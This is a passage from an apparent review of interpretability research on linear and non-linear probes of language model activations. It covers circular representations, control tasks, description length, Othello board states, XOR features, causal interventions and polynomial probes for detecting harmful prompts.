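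Feucht and colleagues later found that Llama-3.1-8B represents months on a circle but adds them with a general addition mechanism, not by moving around the circle. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the internal result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". The circle was present at the month's token throughout the network, but at the final token, where the addition happens, it appeared only several layers after the answer had begun to emerge. These findings are compatible with the earlier interventions, which changed the input day or month, because the model still uses the circle to identify the starting month.

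Two studies examined whether the circle on which models represent weekdays also represents the times between them. Engels and colleagues reported that "very early on Monday" shifted Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday, as would be expected if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this with clock times, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They found shifts in the same directions, but of at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. They also found that 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekdays.

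Steering led to the same conclusion. Moving the activation along the ring barely changed the model's predicted hour, whereas an equally large move along the part of the early–late difference outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them. The weekdays in this model are therefore better described as seven points in a circular order than as a continuous ring, though a linear probe can still read each one.

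### Probes that learn what to predict

The circular probe keeps the linear readout and changes the target, but the researcher has to guess beforehand that the values form a circle. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compare several possible shapes, such as a line, a circle or a set of clusters. For each shape, they calculate how far apart any two values should be, fit a linear projection that reproduces those distances as closely as possible, and measure the error on held-out inputs. In three small language models, dates of birth fitted a circle best when the question was who was oldest, but fitted clusters best when the question was who was born in a given season. The errors for different shapes were often close, so the lowest error is weak evidence for a shape unless the difference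 is statistically significant.

The *Manifold Probe* removes the need to guess. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, fits it in two stages. Suppose each activation x comes with a known value z, such as a year. The first stage looks for a function f of the value that a weighted sum of the activation can predict. It chooses f, w and b together to minimise the sum over all examples of

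(f(z) − w·x − b)²

plus one penalty for large weights and another for a wiggly f. Left alone, this would have the useless solution f = 0 and w = 0, so the probe also requires f to have mean 0 and variance 1. It then finds a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If a network stored t as (t, t²), ordinary regression on t would find only the first coordinate, while the Manifold Probe would find functions that together cover both.

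The second stage finds the direction u that the network uses to store each function, by regressing the activations on f(z). The estimated curve is then

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

Modell proves that with unlimited data this procedure recovers the true curve, up to a shift, if the activation is the sum of a part that depends on z and a part independent of z. For fixed penalties, the first stage reduces to an eigenvalue problem, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor solution. The independence assumption is strong. Release years, for example, are correlated with genre and style, so an estimated "time" curve could partly reflect them. The method also needs many examples, perhaps tens of thousands for a large model, unless the researcher first reduces the number of dimensions.

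Modell applied the probe to Llama 2-7b, using about 29,500 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and about 17,400 places in the United States. The most predictable function of time was almost exactly the year itself. The probe also found others, and after a rotation the first five roughly picked out individual decades, though their R² on held-out works was only 0.34 to 0.44. For places, the best function was more predictable than either latitude or longitude, and many of the rotated functions picked out single states. If the model represented places only as a flat map, a linear probe could not pick out a state in the interior. Adding φ(z) to the activation at the end of a title made the model more likely to give a release year near z, mostly when it was added in the first half of the network.

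### Many linear probes along one curve

Another approach fits a separate linear probe for each of many values and studies how the probes relate to one another. Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026) call this *linear field probing* in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*. They prove that the geometry of the set of probes determines exactly which functions of the value are linearly readable.

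Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, used such probes to read a model's beliefs about a distribution. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and after about 100 numbers its predictions for the next number matched that distribution closely. They trained nine linear probes together to identify which of nine means, from 300 to 700, the distribution had. Accuracy rose from 87% in the first layer to 99% in the last. Probes for nearby means had similar weights, and interpolating between the probes for 300 and 400 approximated the one for 350.

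Linear probes can reach high accuracy on a task like this even when the representation is a straight line, so high accuracy does not show that it is curved. Suppose the model stored the mean as a position t on a straight line. If the probe for each possible mean m gives the score mt − m²/2, the mean closest to t always gets the highest score. Nine such probes can therefore sort nine values perfectly, although no single threshold could separate any of the middle values from all the others. Sarfati and colleagues also found that a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 failed on more distant pairs. This would also happen on a straight line if they kept the same threshold, since 400 and 450 both lie above it.

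Their steering experiment is better evidence of curvature. They moved activations for a mean of 300 in a straight line towards those for a mean of 700. Halfway along, the model's predictions had a much wider spread than the original distribution. When they followed the curve instead, the spread stayed much closer to its original value.

### Concepts with several categories

Animals and countries have no natural order, so there is no obvious curve to fit. *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces*, presented at ICML 2026, models such a concept as an affine subspace. This is a flat set of points b + Lq, where b is a centre, the columns of L are a few directions, and q sets how far to move along each. For "animals", b might be the average activation just before an animal's name, and the columns of L might be the directions along which the activations differ between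 animals.

Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, compared affine subspaces with single directions and fitted curves. They drew random points from each, mixed them into a model's activations while it answered unrelated prompts, and checked whether the output mentioned the concept fluently and in many varieties. On Gemma-3-1B, affine subspaces scored 1.54 to 1.59 out of 2, while two single-direction methods scored 1.04 and 0.68. Much of the gain came from the subspace's centre, since points scattered around it in every direction scored 1.39. However, this simple approach did much worse in the other three models.

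For days of the week, a fitted curve scored higher than the best affine subspace on Gemma-3-27B (1.93 against 1.84) but lower on Llama-3.1-8B (1.71 against 1.81). These scores measure how well a representation steers a model, so they are only indirect evidence about probing.

When a concept's values lie in an affine subspace, weighted sums of an activation's coordinates give its position within that subspace, so linear probes can separate many of the categories. A test of whether an activation belongs to the concept at all is a quadratic probe if it uses distance from the subspace, because computing that distance requires squared terms. Fitted curves depart further from linearity, because a mixture of two points on a curve generally lies off it.

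### Do these findings refute the linear representation hypothesis?

Circular representations refute the version of the linear representation hypothesis in which every concept has one direction, because no single direction puts the days in their circular order. Engels and colleagues present their circles as evidence against this version. Its failure has practical consequences, such as the widened predictions in the steering experiment on means.

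In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on activations for concepts such as power-seeking, then compared the length of the shortest path between two points along the learned surface with the straight-line distance. The ratio was often well above 1, which they treat as grounds for rejecting linearity. Their curved steering method also worked better than a linear one across several behaviours.

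However, the ratio is a poor test of the hypothesis. Opposite points on a circle are π/2, or about 1.57, times farther apart along the circle than straight across, even though the circle lies in a flat plane and a linear probe can read each of the days arranged on it. The ratio as defined also divides a length measured in activation space by one measured in the autoencoder's compressed space, so an autoencoder that only changed the scale could give a ratio above 1 for perfectly flat data.

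The other reading is that one-dimensionality was never the important part. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argues that a representation is linear if it has two properties: different features combine by addition, and a feature becomes more intense by scaling up. Modell and colleagues write the wider hypothesis as

activation = ρ₁v₁ + ρ₂v₂ + …

where ρ is a feature's intensity and v is a vector of length 1 that can point anywhere within that feature's own subspace. If each v is fixed, this is the original hypothesis. If v can turn, its angle can encode the day. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in this wider sense. For someone fitting a probe, the practical difference is small when the question is about one value, since "Tuesday" still has a direction.

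Weekdays may not require a multidimensional feature. Olah suggested that if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, this would favour a true multidimensional feature over a collection of one-dimensional ones. The results of Gupta and colleagues point towards one-dimensional features, at least for Llama-3.1-8B. Seven directions that share a plane would describe its weekdays about as well as a multidimensional feature would.

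A concept stored as distance from a centre is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis than one stored on a circle. The wider version of the hypothesis holds that moving outward along a ray makes a feature stronger without changing its meaning, but in BlueDot's network, moving outward in the plane changed the answer from "country" to "no country". The onion codes in small recurrent networks break the same rule, because the scale of a token's vector encodes the token's position in the sequence.

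## Does a probe's success show that the model stored the concept, or that the probe worked it out?

A probe can succeed because the model stored the concept or because the probe worked it out, and the more powerful the probe, the harder it is to tell which. A powerful probe can find concepts that a linear probe misses, but it can also compute a concept from simpler information or memorise which training inputs have it. In the extreme case, a large neural network with enough labelled examples could learn to tag parts of speech from raw text. If it did equally well on a language model's activations, that would be no evidence about the language model.

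Researchers who studied grammar in language models argued about this question in 2019 and 2020. They didn't settle it, but several of the measurements they proposed are still in use.

### Testing a probe on random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can learn labels that the model has no reason to store. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then built a *control task* by giving every distinct word one of the 45 tags at random. If "dog" drew "adverb", then every "dog" in the data counted as an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two results:

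selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by over 21 points on the random ones, so its small advantage on the real tags may come from memorising. The linear probe memorised a lot too. Selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real and random tags, can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the word is easier to identify from the first layer.

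Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues soon questioned the method in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), asking why a probe should lose credit for memorising when much of knowing a language is memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that learned random tags with 74.48% accuracy. It would have ranked worst of the probes compared on selectivity, which penalises success on random tags, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

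A control task also measures only how much a probe can memorise, not what it can calculate. A quadratic probe in two dimensions has only six weights, so it can memorise almost nothing and would look very selective. But it can still multiply two features that the model stores separately.

Selectivity remains a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, presents it as the baseline. The best recent uses design the control to test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations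 at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Computation adds no information, but it can make information usable

Pimentel and colleagues argued that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train. They treated probing as an attempt to measure the mutual information between a concept T and an activation R,

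I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the concept in bits and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. An imperfect probe can only underestimate this quantity, so a better probe gives a better estimate.

The argument has an awkward consequence. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, says that no calculation on data can increase its information about anything else. Suppose a model gives every sentence S a different activation. Someone with unlimited computing power could then recover the sentence from the activation, so

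I(T; S) ≥ I(T; activation) ≥ I(T; S),

and the two must be equal. The activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same holds for every layer, and even for an untrained network, provided that different sentences get different activations. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about the language and nothing about the model.

Pimentel and colleagues found that probes can miss information that a representation contains. They compared BERT's activations with fastText vectors, which ignore a word's context. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about parts of speech, but in six of eleven languages the probes extracted slightly less from them. They concluded that the field needed to define how *easily* a probe can extract information.

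Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed one two months earlier. They fix a family V of allowed predictors. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average value of −log p that any predictor in V can reach, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label, and let H_V(Y) be the same for predictors that ignore X. The *usable information* is then

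I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with fixed noise, it is R² times the variance of Y. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation, such as decrypting a message.

The ball inside a shell is an extreme case. If the two classes are equally common, the usable information is zero bits for logistic regression, but one bit if the probe also receives ‖x‖². *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states more generally that a highly non-linear code can contain a lot of information but little usable information.

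On this view, asking whether an activation contains a concept makes sense only if you name a family of probes, but the definition doesn't specify which family to use. Linear probes are a natural choice for testing what a single neuron in the next layer could read, but a whole layer can read more, as the layer after the bullseye did in BlueDot's network.

### Charging the probe for its complexity

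Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.9 takes −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits to send, and one with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit. The receiver also needs the probe, so a complicated probe adds more bits to the total.

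One way to include that cost is the *online code*. The sender transmits a small first block of t₁ labels with no model, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A concept that a probe can learn from few examples has a short code. Another version sends the probe's weights explicitly.

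Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with real and random tags, using a neural probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, a difference of only 5.6 points. The online code took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones, compared with about 5,100 for sending the tags with no model at all. The version that sends the probe's weights took 85 and 470 kilobits. Code length was also stable across ten probe settings, so it depends less than accuracy does on arbitrary choices about the probe.

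Description length is a fair way to compare a linear probe with a quadratic one, since the quadratic probe's extra weights lengthen the code unless they improve the predictions enough to compensate. But multiplying two readable features is a simple rule with a short code, so description length can't show whether the model or the probe multiplied them.

### Linear probes need controls too

A linear probe can fit almost any labels when it has few training examples, and Cover's formula, which gave the counts for the seven days of the week, shows how few. For N points in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on) in d dimensions, the number of labellings that a hyperplane can produce is

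2 [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When N is at most d + 1, the total is 2ᴺ, which is every possible labelling. To see why, set a target score of +1 or −1 for each point. This gives N equations in d + 1 unknowns (the d weights and the constant), and general position guarantees a solution. At N = 2(d + 1), exactly half of all labellings are still separable. With 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe can therefore fit any labels on 4,097 examples, and half of all possible labellings on 8,194.

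This explains why all 148 concept probes that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fitted had perfect training scores. Testing on new images removes this problem, but it doesn't show that a probe detects the concept rather than something that usually accompanies it. The researchers tested this by building deliberately wrong probes. For "horse", they collected horse-free images that the ordinary horse probe had wrongly accepted, and trained a new probe to separate those from other horse-free images. Although these probes were trained without any examples of the concept, they detected it with 74% accuracy across all concepts, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet".

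Random labels would not have exposed this. Exposing it requires test inputs that contain the concept without the features that usually accompany it, such as horses indoors, or those features without the concept, such as empty fields.

### Othello: a concept that became linear once relabelled

The best-known case of a non-linear probe succeeding where linear ones failed involves a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs that it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network to predict legal next moves from lists of earlier moves, without ever giving it the board. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this accuracy,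 because a network trained without one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02% on the full range of games.

The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The table gives the range of error rates across the network's eight layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Small neural probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights | 26.7–28.9% | 25.4–26.4% |
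| Trained on championship games | 23.6–24.3% | 9.4–12.8% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4–23.1% | 1.7–11.3% |

The untrained network in the first row is a control. Its activations still carry information about the moves, so if the neural probe had been working out the board from the moves by itself, it should have done well there too. It hardly beat the linear probe, which is good evidence that the trained network, rather than the probe, worked out most of the board. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation of the board seemed to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

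The linear probes' error rates contain a clue that this was wrong. About 47% of squares are occupied. A probe that knew exactly which squares were occupied but guessed the colour at random would be wrong on half of those, or 23.5% of all squares. That is close to how the linear probes did on both trained networks. (The slightly better scores may come from knowing whose turn it is. The player who has just moved has also just flipped some discs, so when black is about to move, a disc is a little more likely to be white.)

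In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg kept the linear probe but changed the labels to whether each Othello disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, linear probes recovered the board state almost perfectly, and moving activations along the probes' directions changed the network's predicted moves. The labels suit the task because the rules are the same for both players when stated in terms of mine and yours, so the network can use the same weights on every turn.

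The relation between the two sets of labels is a product. Let o be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", let s be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then

c = o × s.

A disc labelled "mine" belongs to the player to move, so it is black on black's turn and white on white's turn. If the network stores o (whose disc it is) and s (whose turn it is) along separate directions, black discs sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs sit at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This is the XOR layout, so reading colour requires a probe of degree 2. If we use only positions where black is to move, a linear probe can read colour, and the same weights with their signs reversed work for white's turns.

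So the network stored who owns each disc, and the neural probe worked out the colour. The untrained network was a good control for whether the model tracks the board at all, but not for which variables the model uses.

The interventions couldn't show this either. Li and colleagues edited activations until their neural probe's output changed for one chosen square, and then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could reach. These results show that the network uses its representation of the board. But whose turn it is stays the same during an edit, so changing a black disc to white also changes "mine" to "yours" or the reverse. The edits could therefore work equally well whether the network stored "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours".

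### Linear probes that read too much

In January 2024, Samuel Marks reported in a forum post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, that linear probes could read the XOR of seemingly unrelated features from language models. An example would be "either this statement is true or the prompt contains the word 'banana', but not both". It is hard to see why a model would need this concept. If a linear probe can read it anyway, a linear probe's success doesn't show that the model has any use for the concept.

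One explanation is that XORs are a by-product of neurons that respond to several features at once. Let a and b each be +1 or −1, and take two neurons:

ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b)

The sum is 2 when a and b match and 0 when they differ, so a linear probe on these two neurons can read the XOR. Large layers contain many neurons with mixed inputs, and some of them will produce traces like this without any training pressure. If a model only added a fixed direction for each feature, the four combinations would lie at the corners of a flat parallelogram, and a linear probe couldn't read the XOR. Any non-linear mixing can push one corner out of the plane, and a linear probe with enough examples can then find the difference, however small.

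Another explanation is that the model has a useful feature that happens to coincide with the XOR, as grammaticality does in the earlier subject-verb agreement example.

XOR directions could also make probes fail on new data. Suppose that activations have the form

x = a·u + b·v + ab·m,

where u, v and m are the directions for the two features and for their product. If every training example has b = +1, then a and ab are identical, and the difference-of-means probe for a points along u + m. On new data with b = −1, changing a from −1 to +1 moves the activation along u − m. The probe's score then changes in proportion to

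(u + m)·(u − m) = ‖u‖² − ‖m‖².

The probe still ranks examples correctly if u is longer than m, but ranks them backwards if m is longer. For instance, a truth probe trained only on prompts without "banana" would rank prompts with "banana" backwards if the XOR direction were longer. Linear probes often transfer to new kinds of text, which suggests that XOR directions are usually short. This fits the by-product explanation better than the idea that models compute XORs because they are useful.

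### Do interventions settle the matter?

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) list three conditions for part of a system to represent a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first condition. Causal interventions are the natural next step because they test whether the model uses the information.

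In a common design, the *interchange intervention*, the researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies the part of the activation that supposedly holds the concept from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. To isolate that part, the researcher applies an invertible function φ to both activations, copies some of the resulting coordinates from one to the other, and applies the inverse of φ. If φ is a rotation, this replaces the activation's component in a linear subspace. If the concept is stored as distance from a centre, φ has to be non-linear.

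Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is uninformative if φ can be any invertible function. For any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some φ makes every interchange intervention come out as the algorithm predicts. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that different inputs get different activations at every layer, that some activation at each layer can produce each output, and that the network has enough neurons to fit the algorithm's variables.

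The reason is the same as for Pimentel and colleagues' theorem. If every input has its own activation, φ can identify the input, look up what the algorithm's variable should be and write that value into the chosen coordinates. Its inverse can then turn the swapped coordinates into an activation that yields the required output. Because φ itself supplies the variable's value, the result is no evidence about how the network computes anything.

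The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but their experiments also included networks that could not. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, recording the order of the names. With a non-linear φ, interventions on Pythia models with random weights succeeded 100% of the time. With a linear φ, success in the largest model rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, and was nearly perfect only at the end.

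A linear φ isn't a complete safeguard, since its success rate was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy. Researchers had also disputed earlier whether interventions on linear subspaces create "interpretability illusions", in which an edit changes the output for reasons unrelated to how the model normally works. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the critics' definition.

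The most convincing reply to Sutter and colleagues is to test φ on new kinds of input, because a lookup table has no entries for inputs it wasn't built from. Their non-linear φ failed when they used different names for training and testing, and they agree that generalisation should play a crucial role in this kind of analysis. The new inputs have to differ in a way that matters, however, since the same φ did generalise to new sentences with familiar names. Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and even accept that, in a minimal sense, the network implements every such algorithm. But they argue that an explanation is good only if it helps to predict what the model will do in new situations, and a contrived φ won't.

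Another reply is to restrict φ without making it linear. For a radial code, φ can convert a position in one plane into a distance and an angle and leave everything else unchanged. In a 64-dimensional layer, the plane, the centre and the stretch of the axes take fewer than 200 numbers to specify, too few to encode much of a lookup table. The interventions on BlueDot's network used this kind of φ. Sutter and colleagues' objection applies much more strongly to a φ that is a deep neural network.

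### An order of tests for a concept that a linear probe misses

The cheapest explanations should come first, and each step below assumes that the previous ones haven't already explained the failure.

1. **Confirm the failure.** Compare training accuracy with held-out accuracy and AUC, and try neighbouring layers, including points before and after any ReLU. If the probe fits the training data but not new data, it may only need more examples.
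2. **Check that the trained model did something.** Fit a small neural probe to the same activations and to those of a copy of the model with random weights. If it does equally well on both, it is probably working from the raw input. If it fails on both, the concept may be absent or in a code that the probe can't learn, as with the onion codes.
3. **Look for better labels.** Split the data by other variables that might matter, such as whose turn it is, and fit a linear probe within each group. If the probes work but their weights have opposite signs, the concept is probably a product, and the model may store one of its factors linearly.
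4. **Fit the simplest curved probe that works.** Use a single product or a quadratic probe in a few dimensions. Compare its description length with that of the linear probe, and run a control task aimed at whatever shortcut seems most likely. If a single product is enough, examine its two factors, because they may be the variables that the model stores.
5. **Test on combinations missing from the training data.** This helps to separate the concept from its usual companions and from any XORs that the probe has picked up.
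6. **Intervene with the shape that the probe found.** Change only the distance, or only one factor of the product, and predict in advance which outputs should change and which should not. Fit φ on one kind of input, test it on another, and repeat the whole procedure on the copy with random weights. If the edits work equally well there, φ is doing the work.

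## How much do linear probes miss in language models as they are?

For most concepts that researchers have tested in language models, a non-linear probe does little or no better than a linear one on the same activations. In the exceptions, a curved boundary may separate the classes, but a linear probe can also fail because it uses the wrong token, averages over too many tokens, or is tested on inputs that differ from its training inputs.

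### Places, dates and numbers

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran tens of thousands of names and headlines through the Llama-2 models and saved the activation at the last token of each. They trained two kinds of probe, linear probes and neural networks with 256 hidden units, to predict where each place is or when each person died, work came out or headline appeared. The table gives R² on held-out names for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters.

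| Dataset | Names | Linear probe | Neural probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Across these six datasets and three model sizes, the neural probe did better than the linear probe in nine comparisons and worse in nine. Its largest gain was 0.020 and its largest loss was 0.097. The losses must come from overfitting or poor training, because a neural probe can reproduce any linear probe's weighted sum s as ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s). Better training might have produced slightly larger gains. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) likewise found no clear advantage for neural probes of the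 same width at reading the value of a number.

*More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) reports a different result for the coordinates of cities in two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). Neural probes consistently beat linear ones in both, and by more in GPT-Neo.

The choice of target may explain part of the difference. Longitude jumps from 180° to −180° in the Pacific, and a weighted sum can't reproduce that jump. But Gurnee and Tegmark also predicted longitude and saw almost no gain from a nonlinear probe, so the target can't be the whole explanation. The two studies also used different models and pooled activations differently. Chen and colleagues averaged the activations of all the tokens in a padded prompt, "The latitude and longitude of [city] is", whereas Gurnee and Tegmark read only the last token of the name. An experiment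 that varied the model and the pooling separately would show which matters.

### Spatial relations and turning around

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B to identify which of six spatial relations a sentence describes. The sentences followed a template, as in "The cup is above the table." Linear probes were 100% accurate at all three layers tested, and neural probes were 100%, 100% and 97% accurate. This is weak evidence about geometry because the sentence contains the answer as a word, and because a neural probe could not do better than the linear probes' 100%.

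Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, set a harder task. Their 19,591 texts describe someone standing in a room who makes between two and five turns, such as "to the right by 270 degrees". Linear probes at the end of each turn's description recovered the turn's direction and angle with over 99% accuracy in most layers, but they were much less accurate at recovering which way the person was now facing. Neural probes raised accuracy in both Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model also trained on images. As with linear probes, accuracy was higher in Qwen, where it rose until about layer 20 and then fell.

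Yang and colleagues reasonably preferred linear probes, since a neural probe could solve part of this task by itself. After one turn, the person faces right of the starting position if they turned right by 90° or left by 270°, and faces left if they turned left by 90° or right by 270°. This is the XOR layout, with direction and angle as the two coordinates. Linear probes read both almost perfectly, so a neural probe could combine them even if the model never did. Accuracy after later turns is better evidence about the model, because the answer then also depends on where the person was facing before.

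### Harmful prompts and truncated polynomials

The most thorough comparison for a concept of practical importance is Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, using the average activation z over all of a prompt's tokens. Their *truncated polynomial classifier* starts with the score of an ordinary linear probe,

s₁ = w·z + b,

and adds one correction for each degree k from 2 to 5:

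sₖ = sₖ₋₁ + λₖ,₁(uₖ,₁·z)ᵏ + λₖ,₂(uₖ,₂·z)ᵏ + … + λₖ,₆₄(uₖ,₆₄·z)ᵏ

Each u is a learned direction and each λ is a learned weight. The degree-2 correction is a sum of squares, which can express the low-rank products described earlier. Using only 64 directions per degree keeps the probe small. Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 coordinates at each layer, so the linear probe has 5,377 weights and the degree-5 polynomial has about 1.4 million. Giving every product of five coordinates its own weight would require about 37 quadrillion weights.

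The researchers train one degree at a time. They first fit the linear probe by logistic regression and freeze it. They then train the degree-2 correction to minimise the logistic loss of s₂, freeze that, and continue up to degree 5. This makes every partial sum a usable classifier, and stopping at degree 1 gives exactly the linear probe. When they trained all the degrees together, the partial sums were unreliable.

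A monitor can therefore stop early on clear cases. After each degree, it converts the score to a probability and stops if the probability is close enough to 0 or 1. Suppose the limits are 0.1 and 0.9. A linear score of 3 gives a probability of 0.95, so the monitor stops immediately. A linear score of 1 gives 0.73, so the monitor adds the degree-2 correction. If that raises the score to 2.5 (a probability of 0.92), it stops. On Gemma, stopping early often matched the full polynomial while using slightly more weights per prompt than the linear probe, because most prompts never reached the higher degrees.

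The training data were 86,800 prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset that includes many prompts written to evade safeguards. The researchers held out a random fifth for validation and tested on a separate set of about 1,700. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags).

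| Model | Linear, validation | Degree 5, validation | Linear, test | Neural, test | Degree 5, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.83 | 98.34 | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.77 | 97.62 | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.37 | 98.13 | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.10 | 97.18 | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

On the test set, the polynomial scored 0.9 points higher than the linear probe on average. With 1,700 prompts, an accuracy near 88% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the gap on any one model could be partly due to chance.

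Both probes scored about ten points or more lower on test than on validation, a drop far larger than the difference between the two probes. The test prompts or their labels must differ from the training data in some way, or the training set may contain near-duplicates that make validation too easy. The polynomial probe removed between 24% and 44% of the linear probe's shortfall from a perfect score on validation prompts, but at most 10% on test prompts. So there is some curvature that a richer probe can use, but the polynomial probe also misses most of what the linear probe misses on new prompts.

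The choice of layer accounts for some of the remaining gap. In Llama 3.2 3B, the polynomial probe led by 1.3 points at layer 16, but the linear probe did better at layer 12. At layer 12, where both probes scored highest on validation, their test scores are 84.62 and 84.78.

### What a small gap implies about harmfulness

These scores show that models don't store harmfulness only as distance from a centre that both classes share. If they did, a logistic probe would do no better than a constant guess. A radial code of this kind could still exist alongside a linear one, as it does in BlueDot's network just before the ReLU.

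A small gap doesn't show that harmfulness has a single direction either. Suppose a model had separate directions for three kinds of harm, with requests for weapons at (1, 0, 0), hate speech at (0, 1, 0), privacy violations at (0, 0, 1) and harmless prompts at (0, 0, 0). The linear rule x₁ + x₂ + x₃ > ½ would separate all three kinds from the harmless prompts, even though the model would have no general concept of harm.

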